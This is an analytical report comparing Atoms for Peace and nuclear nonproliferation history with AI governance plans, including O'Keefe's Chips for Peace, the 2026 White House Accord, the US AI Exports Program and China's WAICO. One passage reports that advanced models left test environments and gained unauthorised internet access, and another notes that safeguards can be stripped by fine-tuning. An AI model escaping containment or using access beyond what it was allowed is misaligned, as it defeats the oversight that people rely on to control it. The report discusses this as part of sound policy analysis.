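West Germany and Japan won limits on these inspections before they would ratify the treaty. On routine visits, inspectors checked material the country had declared, at points agreed in advance. A government could therefore hide a separate programme, as Iraq did after joining the treaty. The Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme in 1991, and in 1997 the Board approved a stronger protocol, but each country has to accept it separately.

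### The American arsenal after 1960

The Department of Energy has published the size of the American stockpile as of the end of each fiscal year, not counting retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

| Year | Warheads | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,638 | Eisenhower's last full year in office |
| 1967 | 31,255 | Highest number, a year before the treaty |
| 1970 | 26,008 | Treaty takes effect |
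| 1974 | 28,537 | India's nuclear test |
| 1989 | 22,217 | Berlin Wall falls |
| 1992 | 13,708 | First full year after the Soviet Union's collapse |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Last year in the published series |

At its peak, the U.S. stockpile was almost 27 times as large as in the year of the speech. In these years, the United States came closest to Eisenhower's aim in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson cut production of enriched uranium and plutonium and Moscow announced cuts of its own. Johnson said the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, which suggests it already had plenty of material. The United States kept adding warheads for another three years.

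Article VI does not seem to have had much effect on the size of the American stockpile either. The stockpile began to fall before the treaty took effect, then rose by about 2,700 warheads between 1971 and 1974. It fell by 15 per cent from 1970 to 1989, and by 38 per cent in the next three years, as the Soviet Union broke up and American forces gave up most of their short-range nuclear weapons. The dates suggest that the end of the Cold War mattered far more than the treaty, though the treaty may have made these cuts easier to agree on or harder to reverse.

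The total explosive power of the US arsenal fell sharply in 1961 as the country retired its largest bombs. Changes in aircraft, missiles and accuracy explain this, and there is little sign that anyone retired the bombs to honour a promise.

The treaty may have made the United States slightly less secretive about its arsenal. When the Department of Energy released its latest stockpile figures, it gave American commitments under the treaty as one reason for publishing them. The same figures show that disarmament has slowed. The stockpile has stayed between about 3,700 and 3,800 warheads since 2017. The United States dismantled 1,369 retired weapons in 1994 but only 69 in 2023, with about 2,000 still waiting to be dismantled.

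### New rules for suppliers

After India's test, governments that exported nuclear technology could no longer rely on a promise of peaceful use alone. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed to sell listed items only if the buyer accepted inspection and ruled out nuclear explosives. A buyer could no longer avoid one supplier's strict rule by going to another in the group.

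Supplier countries also tried to control knowledge. If a country bought a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium and later built a copy, it would have to put the copy under inspection. West Germany's 1975 deal with Brazil extended this to any plant Brazil built within twenty years that used essentially the same process. Fischer doubts how well this could work, since it relied largely on the buyer to report the copy. Brazilian engineers reportedly used what they had learned about handling uranium gas under the German deal in a separate, uninspected programme with a different enrichment method.

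American pressure stopped some sales. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and France withdrew from a similar sale to Pakistan, though only after handing over the blueprints. The suppliers began requiring buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear work only after the Gulf War. In 2008, at Washington's urging, they exempted India from this requirement, the country whose nuclear test had led them to form their group.

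Congress went further than the suppliers with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required most countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities before they could buy American reactors or fuel. It also required the government to try to renegotiate almost all its existing nuclear agreements. The inspection rule was close to the condition Isidor Rabi had pointed to in his 1955 warning, but by 1978 the United States was no longer the only supplier. When the United States and India quarrelled over fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, France took over the supply.

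Customers that had kept their promises resented the stricter American export law. Yugoslavia, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was building a power station at Krško with an American reactor formally supplied by the IAEA. When Washington asked to renegotiate, Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors went to Vienna to complain to the agency. Its head raised the matter with Vice President Walter Mondale, who said he could not change the law. Yugoslavia had a fair grievance, because it had accepted the original terms and had a right to peaceful technology under Article IV of the treaty. But the episode shows that by 1978 the United States was prepared to accept some diplomatic damage and lost sales to control its exports, something it had usually avoided in the 1950s.

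### Getting the fuel back

The small reactors that Eisenhower's programme had spread around the world often used highly enriched uranium, and new export rules did not affect fuel already abroad. In 1978 American engineers began developing replacement fuel with less than 20 per cent U-235. A fuel plate that holds 100 grams of U-235 contains about 108 grams of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment, but more than 500 grams at just under 20 per cent. Because the extra uranium had to fit into the same space, the engineers had to make much denser fuel before many reactors could switch. Once a reactor has switched, its owner no longer needs the old fuel and can send it away.

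The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, now runs this work. The agency says that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports in *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* that 25 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium in the past two decades.

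The recovery was large, but comparing the 7,350 kilograms with the 18,600 kilograms of U-235 that the United States exported in highly enriched fuel between 1957 and 1996 does not show how much of the American fuel is still abroad. The amount recovered includes plutonium and uranium that the Soviet Union had supplied, and it counts the whole weight of the uranium, not only the U-235. Reactors had also used up part of the exported U-235, and some fuel had been returned before 1996.

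Some of the fuel stayed abroad for decades. In spring 2026 a team from the United States, Britain, Venezuela and the IAEA removed the last highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's only reactor, RV-1, which had been shut since the early 1990s. RTTNews' *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026) notes that the fuel came from Atoms for Peace. The uranium weighed about 13.5 kilograms, roughly half of what IAEA inspectors consider enough for a bomb. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026), it went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the US government once made plutonium for weapons, and technicians there will process it for reuse.

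## Does the comparison between Atoms for Peace and AI hold?

Officials could still collect Venezuela's old reactor fuel in 2026 because the uranium was still there, but they could not take back an AI model that a foreign government had copied. Differences like this make Atoms for Peace a poor template for governing AI. The episode is more useful as a warning about publicity, because a government can win praise for sharing a technology while it rushes to build the most dangerous form of it.

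### Who has drawn the comparison

Many people who compare AI with nuclear technology are thinking of the IAEA. Röhrlich recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named it as a precedent in his testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. A few writers start from Eisenhower's programme itself.

*AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) proposed an American programme modelled on Atoms for Peace. Roberts, a political scientist at RAND who had worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the State Department, wanted Washington to share AI for purposes such as farming and medicine with countries that joined in global controls. These would mainly cover military AI, for example by keeping humans responsible for decisions to kill. He accepted that India and Pakistan had used technology from Atoms for Peace in their weapons work, but thought the programme had made the world safer by leading to inspections. He also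 wanted the Pentagon to lead the effort with technology firms, and to make the world safe for a technology "valuable to U.S. industry and to humanity", the same mixture of motives as in Eisenhower's programme.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers a fuller plan. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its allies to make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day, within their own borders.
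2. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with poorer countries.
3. They would keep outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, mostly by controlling exports of the specialised chips that train and run large models.

Sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and control over chips would give them a reason to stay. O'Keefe compares the role of chips to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear controls, but calls the comparison imperfect because chips have far more harmless uses.

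Amritanshu Prasad and Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, are more doubtful. In their series *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, they describe Eisenhower's plan as a grand bargain in which countries would accept oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. They credit it with helping to create the IAEA, but think it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases and hardened the divisions of the Cold War. They fear that restricting chips would repeat this and might provoke an arms race.

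Prasad and Hatz would rather limit dangerous abilities than hardware, and they suggest "if-then commitments" as one way to do so. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents these as a way to prepare for risks without slowing AI unnecessarily. A developer might promise, for example, that if tests show a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until safeguards prevent this. Such a promise restricts the developer little until the tests find something, so it is easier to sign than a ban. But the tests have to be good, and someone besides the developer has to see the results. Otherwise the commitment, like India's promise about the Cirus reactor, relies more on trust than on inspection.

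The bargain that Prasad and Hatz describe fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than Eisenhower's own offer, which did not ask for inspection in return. The treaty is therefore the better model for anyone who wants to trade AI's benefits for restraint, while the 1950s are an example of what happens when a supplier shares first and asks for controls afterwards. O'Keefe seems to recognize this, as he says he drew loosely on the treaty and the IAEA, and his plan ties sharing to controls from the beginning.

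Röhrlich thinks Eisenhower's proposal was partly a claim to leadership and was also meant to turn public attention from the military atom to the peaceful one. The first point applies to AI too, since she sees national and international bodies now competing to write the rules. Rules written to claim leadership may still be good, but rivals will notice the claim. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concluded that Moscow rejected the Baruch plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI plan that locks in one country's lead. O'Keefe's plan is open to this objection, since a group of American allies would decide who gets chips.

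O'Keefe's plan does go further than Eisenhower's in one respect, because members would have to regulate frontier AI at home, whereas Eisenhower left his own arsenal alone. Yet O'Keefe admits that governments may find it harder to regulate AI that they build for themselves, or may go easy on their national champions. Eisenhower also avoided this part of the problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address it more directly. They propose that Washington and Beijing lead an agreement to cap how much computing anyone may use to train a model and to ban dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. Because it would limit the leaders as well as everyone else, their proposal is closer to Baruch's than to Eisenhower's.

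### Where the two cases are alike

In both nuclear technology and AI, the same equipment can serve peaceful and dangerous uses. The Cirus research reactor made plutonium for a bomb. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This likeness does not prove much, since people can misuse chemistry and aircraft too. The closer likeness is that a supplier who shares the technology for peaceful use also hands over some of what a recipient needs for the dangerous one.

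The United States also has something valuable to share. In the 1950s it had uranium and the plants to make much more. In 2024, O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain for AI chips. The government can control who buys these chips, though it does not own them as it owned the uranium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an American rule that would have sorted countries into three groups for access to chips and to the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration was then planning to replace the rule.

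The reasons given for sharing AI also resemble those for Atoms for Peace. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to support useful AI applications abroad. It expected this to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing and make the United States their "AI partner of choice". Cheap American reactor fuel had a similar effect in Sweden. Sharing technology for competitive reasons can therefore also restrain the recipient, and the motive alone does not show whether the sharing is harmful.

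O'Keefe warns that his plan may have to compete with Chinese technical aid that comes with fewer conditions, and Washington had the same trouble with Soviet offers to India. The pressure on a supplier to drop its conditions may be greater this time. Soviet offers in the 1950s were mostly modest, while Klyman and Piliero say that the United States and China together control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They also note that anyone can download many models only one generation behind the best. A government that dislikes American conditions may therefore not need a rival's help.

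The comparison is weakest in how the public sees the danger. Eisenhower spoke to people who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and his officials later had to deal with the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon*. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by two experts that the news site Minval published in Russian translation, argues that AI has had no such event and that its danger still feels abstract to most people, which makes it hard to build lasting support for controls. Governments therefore have less fear to calm, but they are also under less pressure to accept limits. Röhrlich cautions against making too much of this difference, because Hiroshima did not by itself persuade leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

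A visitor to the Tokyo exhibition had to trust the guide about what atomic energy would do for her, but many people today also use AI for peaceful purposes and can judge some of the promises for themselves. They are less able to judge claims about military systems or unreleased models.

### Where the two cases differ

Specialists can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how much U-235 it contains. No such measurement exists for AI. Klyman and Piliero argue that no ability or "mode" separates a peaceful system from a harmful one. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that regulators were converging on extra scrutiny for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

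This threshold is hard to keep useful. Belfield thinks that by 2030 a company might train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 2,000 times the threshold, so regulators would have to keep raising it to avoid catching large numbers of ordinary models. But better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the amount needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need an eighth of that in three years and fall below the threshold. A policy brief by PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, contrasts the fixed amounts of uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors watch for with computing, where the significant quantity "will always be a moving target".

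But the nuclear line was less clear than this suggests. Klyman and Piliero say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium have no peaceful purpose, yet the United States itself exported highly enriched uranium for research reactors, and some countries have separated plutonium to reuse it in power stations. Röhrlich argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where the line was, and that they had to negotiate it. They could negotiate one for AI too, but maintaining it would be harder, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, while the amount of computing needed for a dangerous ability may keep falling.

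A second difficulty for a supplier is that AI models can be copied. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. The closest may be the plutonium chemistry that the United States published in the 1950s and could not take back. But India still needed years of work and a large building to use that chemistry, whereas someone with enough chips can run a downloaded model immediately. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples).

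Yet a supplier does not have to hand over the weights. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes cheap access to models, computing power reserved for a country, and help in building local expertise. These leave a supplier with different amounts of control, as the different kinds of nuclear help do.

| Help with AI | Closest help under Atoms for Peace | What the supplier can do if the recipient breaks its promise |
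|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Reactor fuel, delivered a batch at a time | Cut it off |
| Chips installed in the recipient's country | A research reactor | Refuse repairs and replacements |
| Training for local engineers | Courses at Argonne and Oak Ridge | Very little |
| A copy of the model's weights | Published plutonium chemistry | Very little |

O'Keefe worries that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. A supplier could avoid most of this risk by offering only access. But the recipient would then depend on the supplier, and governments that want their own industry, as India did in the 1950s, may not value such an offer much. O'Keefe wants sharing to strengthen recipients and to withstand their leaving. These aims conflict because the help that makes a country most independent is also the help that the supplier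 can't withdraw.

Another difference is the role of private firms. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Eisenhower could promise uranium because his government owned it. A president who promises to share AI, or to slow it down, needs companies to cooperate. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the head of an AI company with an American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions, although with AI the harm comes later, when other people misuse what the company has released. A company could release a model worldwide without anything like the agreements that Washington required before it exported a reactor.

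Private development may make AI easier to control in one way. O'Keefe thinks his plan would work best if private firms do most of the building, because a government can regulate a company more readily than itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made weapons and promoted reactors, is an example of a government regulating itself. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, far fewer than the number of governments that took part in Atoms for Peace.

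Verification can mean checking what a country did with its equipment or checking whether an AI system is safe. On the first, Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and thinks checks on AI could become manageable if they focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. Belfield describes one proposal, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only that the chip is busy, so the company keeps its secrets. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, but the method resembles the material accounting and site visits that nuclear inspectors use.

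Nuclear safeguards help less with the second task. An IAEA inspector had to confirm that a kilogram of uranium was still there, not predict how it would behave in a new situation. Prasad and Hatz say that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult at present. This is probably the most serious gap in any bargain that offers "safe" AI in return for restraint, because the parties would have no agreed way to tell whether the supplier had delivered it.

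The last difference is that a government that received a reactor still needed years of work to build a bomb, which gave others a chance to notice, whereas a capable AI model might itself be the dangerous item. The *Foreign Affairs* article mentions disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their advanced models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It calls the significance of these incidents ambiguous, since none has caused large-scale damage. But if a model can break into computer systems, a country that receives it to improve its hospitals' software could also use it in an attack. Safeguards on such a model would have to work by the time it is delivered. The gap between receiving a model and having a weapon is wider for biological weapons, where a user would still need materials and a laboratory.

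### Critics of nuclear analogies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most direct case against using the nuclear regime as a model for governing AI. It describes the regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and argues that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

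Belfield reaches the opposite conclusion about chips. He finds that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Both may be right, since Belfield describes the supply chain as it stood in 2024 and the AI Frontiers article is about how long it will last. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if AI progress came to depend less on computing power. The American lead in nuclear supply did not last, and France took over supplying the fuel for Tarapur.

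The AI Frontiers article also argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old bomb changes how others treat it, while AI gives advantages by degrees. This weakens the case for a treaty that divides countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Instead of an IAEA for AI, the article recommends building on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero similarly prefer agreements about conduct to limits on technology. They cite the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restrained how warships behaved near each other without limiting their number.

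The *Foreign Affairs* article also criticises the design, but on different grounds, questioning whether the nuclear rules worked as well as admirers suppose. Like Robichaud, it argues that treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed countries, nine today. It adds that Israeli air strikes ended the programmes in Iraq and Syria, and that cost put off Switzerland. Determined countries that could withstand the pressure, such as North Korea, got the bomb anyway.

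Gibbons worries about a different nuclear comparison, with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks such comparisons distract from the need to give the government time to deal with AI's dangers. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, similarly warns that equating AI with nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Neither objection is aimed at Atoms for Peace, but a government can use both stories at once, telling its own legislators that it must win a race and other countries that it wants to share, much as Eisenhower's government did.

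Hatz defends the comparison without denying the differences. She finds that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies failed, and find ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. The differences can also be instructive, for example when they explain why IAEA-style inspection would miss a copied AI model. Her defense is less persuasive for particular designs, since most of the research she reviews on an IAEA for AI also stresses the IAEA's limits as a template.

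### A design or a warning

Some objections are fatal to Atoms for Peace as a design but barely matter to it as a warning about publicity.

| Objection | As a design for governing AI | As a warning about publicity |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no weapons-grade line | Weakens it badly | Matters little |
| Anyone can copy a model | Weakens it badly if states share weights, less if they share access | Matters little |
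| Private firms build AI | Cuts both ways | Weakens it somewhat |
| Nobody can reliably verify that a model is safe | Weakens it badly | Strengthens it |
| The nuclear rules had mixed results | Weakens it | Matters little |
| AI is a general technology, not a weapon | Weakens it | Weakens it somewhat |

The warning applies to any leading state that offers the peaceful uses of a technology to the world without letting the offer limit its own most dangerous work. In Eisenhower's case, the National Security Council had already ruled out such a limit in NSC 162/2. That decision did not depend on uranium's physical properties, so a government could make the same one about AI.

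The warning is more pressing for AI because claims about AI are hard to verify. Foreign governments could eventually compare the uranium Washington delivered with what it had promised. If nobody can reliably test whether a model is safe, a government that advertises its AI as safe is less likely to be proved wrong.

Few researchers have used the precedent in this way. The cautionary lessons in Hatz's review mostly concern secrecy, the failure of the Baruch plan and the weaknesses of the IAEA. Barnhart's study of how the pursuit of prestige drove the American-Soviet space race is closer to the subject of publicity. Röhrlich comes closer still, but only in a passing remark about turning attention to the peaceful atom.

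The warning rests on one case, and historians have not shown that the peace campaign made the American buildup easier. That is too little evidence to predict that publicity about AI in hospitals will speed up military AI. The 1950s support the more modest warning that praise for sharing technology is poor evidence of military restraint.

Private firms also complicate the comparison. Historians can compare Eisenhower's words with his own orders, but today a government may promise caution about systems that companies build, or a company may promise caution while its government urges speed. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, we can learn more about a government's restraint from the rules it imposes on its own companies than from its generosity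 abroad.

The strongest objection to the warning is that growth in AI is not an arms buildup. A new data centre may serve hospitals and armies at the same time, unlike the warheads that the United States added in the 1950s. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole but see a possible arms race in military uses. The warning applies most clearly to those uses. For example, the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame reports that in January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".

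Whether the warning extends to commercial frontier models depends on how dangerous one thinks they are. The AI Frontiers article argues that AI is "not a weapon at all". If so, a government that offers AI to the world while its companies race ahead is only promoting an industry. Someone who expects the next models to be able to attack power grids or escape human control will think that government is repeating Atoms for Peace, when the United States gave other countries research reactors while building up its nuclear arsenal.

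## What does the precedent say to look for in a state's responsible-AI campaign?

Since a government's gifts are weak evidence of its restraint, anyone judging a responsible-AI campaign needs something better to look at. The record of Atoms for Peace suggests six questions, and we can put them to three current campaigns:

- the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety commitment that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026;
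- the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington helps its companies sell AI abroad;
- China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, which led to a new international organisation in Shanghai.

By December 2026 some of the answers were clear, but all three campaigns were too young for others.

### The six questions and Eisenhower's answers

1. Does the promise cost the government anything it would use in the race? Eisenhower's cost very little, because the American enrichment plants could soon replace the uranium he offered the IAEA in about five weeks.
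2. Is the buildup itself on the table? It was not. Shortly before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a policy under which the hope of a settlement could not delay the growth of American strength.
3. Who planned the campaign, and for which audience? The idea of pooling uranium came from Eisenhower, but his adviser on psychological warfare ran the planning. The public at home and abroad got a televised speech, and Moscow got a day's notice.
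4. Could a recipient turn what it receives to the dangerous use, and were checks in place before delivery? It sometimes could, and the checks were uneven. India made bomb plutonium with the help of American heavy water that came without inspections.
5. Did the planners expect the rival to accept? They wanted terms that Moscow could accept, and they also meant to benefit if it refused.
6. Does a lasting body with powers result? The IAEA did, but its inspections became serious only after Moscow changed its mind in 1963.

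Someone following the news in 1954 could have answered only some of these questions. Eisenhower's speech was public, and a careful reader would have noticed that it set no limit on weapons. But the size of the arsenal stayed secret until the 1990s, and historians learned from private letters what the planners wanted. We should expect the same gaps today, especially for the third and fifth questions.

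The second question is the most useful for judging restraint, because a government can do well on the other five while its arsenal grows without limit. A campaign with bad answers can still do some good. Atoms for Peace does badly on the first two questions, but it trained doctors and engineers and led to an inspection system that others later put to good use.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces much of the signed text, in which the companies commit themselves to four layers of control:

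1. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and in use. They will pay special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

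According to Republic World, the summit followed suggestions from technology executives that they should slow frontier AI development or risk losing control of it. Slowing down would have set them back in the race. None of the four layers slows development or limits the size of a training run, so the direct cost is staff time and auditors' fees. That cost could rise if an auditor's findings delayed a new model, because the companies promise to fix the problems that are found. But the four layers don't include a promise to stop training or selling a model in the meantime.

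It is odd that the president signed, because all four layers apply to companies. The government accepts no duties for the AI it buys or builds for itself, including the military systems it promised in January 2026 to speed up. Eisenhower offered uranium that his government owned, whereas Trump signed promises that other people have to keep. Those people may also leave their jobs. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, and within seven weeks Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described him as its former chief executive. Nvidia still took part in the next meeting.

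That meeting, on 3 December, gave the Accord some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these dates, whereas Eisenhower's speech set none. But the order is awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably apply.

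The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. In the 1960s a government could reject a particular IAEA inspector, but it could not hire one. Auditors paid by the companies they audit may still do honest work, as accountants often do, but accountants follow common standards that courts and regulators enforce. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to write such standards, and what they write will matter more than the number of layers.

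The signatories name customers and the public as their audience, saying they expect the four layers to give both groups confidence that the technology is working as intended. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the order places no obligations on private parties. In October Trump posted that the White House considers people who keep using the old term "THE ENEMY". This is plainly branding, but it is hardly evidence of why the Accord has its terms. The papers that might explain those terms, the counterparts of Jackson's 1953 letters, are not public.

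### The American AI Exports Program

The White House announced the exports programme in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The programme offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and finished applications. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, explains the programme as an effort to keep other countries from turning to China.

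Consortia of companies put the packages together. At least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware should be American, and the models should come from American-owned and controlled companies. A consortium can't include Chinese companies or use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department makes some exceptions for foreign companies that want to supply the hardware or the model in their own country.

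Commerce received 78 applications between April and June 2026. In November it selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The selected consortia get government help with marketing but no guarantee of a contract. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists priority in export licensing and in access to federal finance among the benefits, and adds that from 30 November other groups could apply to supply a single foreign deal without offering the whole package. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office as the main national gateway for these exports.

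The programme gives up very little that Washington would use in the race, because the packages are for sale. Exports may leave fewer chips for training models at home while chips are scarce, though an American cloud company may well own the exported chips. The revenue could also help finance more data centres at home. GPPi notes that investors are pressing companies to show income from the data centres they are building, and that foreign sales would supply some. In the 1950s, by contrast, it was the weapons plants that made it practical for Eisenhower to offer uranium abroad.

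The programme compares more favourably with Atoms for Peace on checks before delivery. When Commerce named the first consortia on 16 November, it also released rules on advanced chips, which took effect three days later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

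GPPi expects the exports programme to court Brazil and Indonesia, which are both on that list. The two policies are more compatible than they seem, because the licence requirement for the five countries does not cover chips going to American companies that file the necessary reports. The rule against diversion therefore also gives American suppliers an advantage, in effect. For example, an American company could equip a data centre in Jakarta without that licence, while an Indonesian competitor would need one.

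These checks mostly concern who uses the chips, above all whether Chinese companies do. They are less suited to catching a government that is on good terms with Washington and uses American AI to break into its neighbour's computers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the same rules removed the Biden administration's January 2025 licence requirement for the weights of advanced models. The government never enforced the larger set of rules that included this requirement, so removing it may have changed little in practice, though weights are among the hardest kinds of help to take back.

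It is less clear than the official language suggests who planned the programme and how carefully. GPPi offers two readings. In one, the administration had no clear idea of what the programme should be, and Commerce was looking to companies for direction. In the other, the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy that ties other countries to American suppliers. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture. Either way, the rules exclude Chinese companies, so the programme leaves no room for an offer to the rival.

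### China's action plan and its new organisation

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Most of the plan's thirteen points concern access to AI, digital infrastructure, common standards and training for poorer countries, though the plan also covers safety. The proposal became a treaty a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, and the number later rose to 38.

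The treaty creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. According to a review of the treaty's articles by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build their skills, bring their rules and technical standards closer together, and encourage open-source development. It covers only civilian AI, which excludes every member's military work, including China's. The civilian limit resembles the promise India gave for the Cirus reactor, because inspection is not among the organisation's listed functions.

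Open-source development raises the fourth question most sharply. GPPi reports that Chinese companies have recently released several open-weight models that come close to the best American ones. WAICO had no part in these releases, but if it encourages more of them, there will be no delivery to inspect, because anyone can download the models. Many poorer countries will see this as an advantage, since no supplier can cut them off.

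In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Magliveras thinks its promoters are mainly interested in those countries. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July, and that people in the West tend to regard the organisation as a show.

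The offer may still be sincere. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. A poorer country is more likely to get one in Shanghai than in a meeting of six American companies. Membership is open to all states, so the United States could apply. That would have satisfied Jackson's first requirement, an offer that the rival could reasonably accept. We can't yet tell whether Beijing expected Washington to accept or planned to use a refusal as Jackson did.

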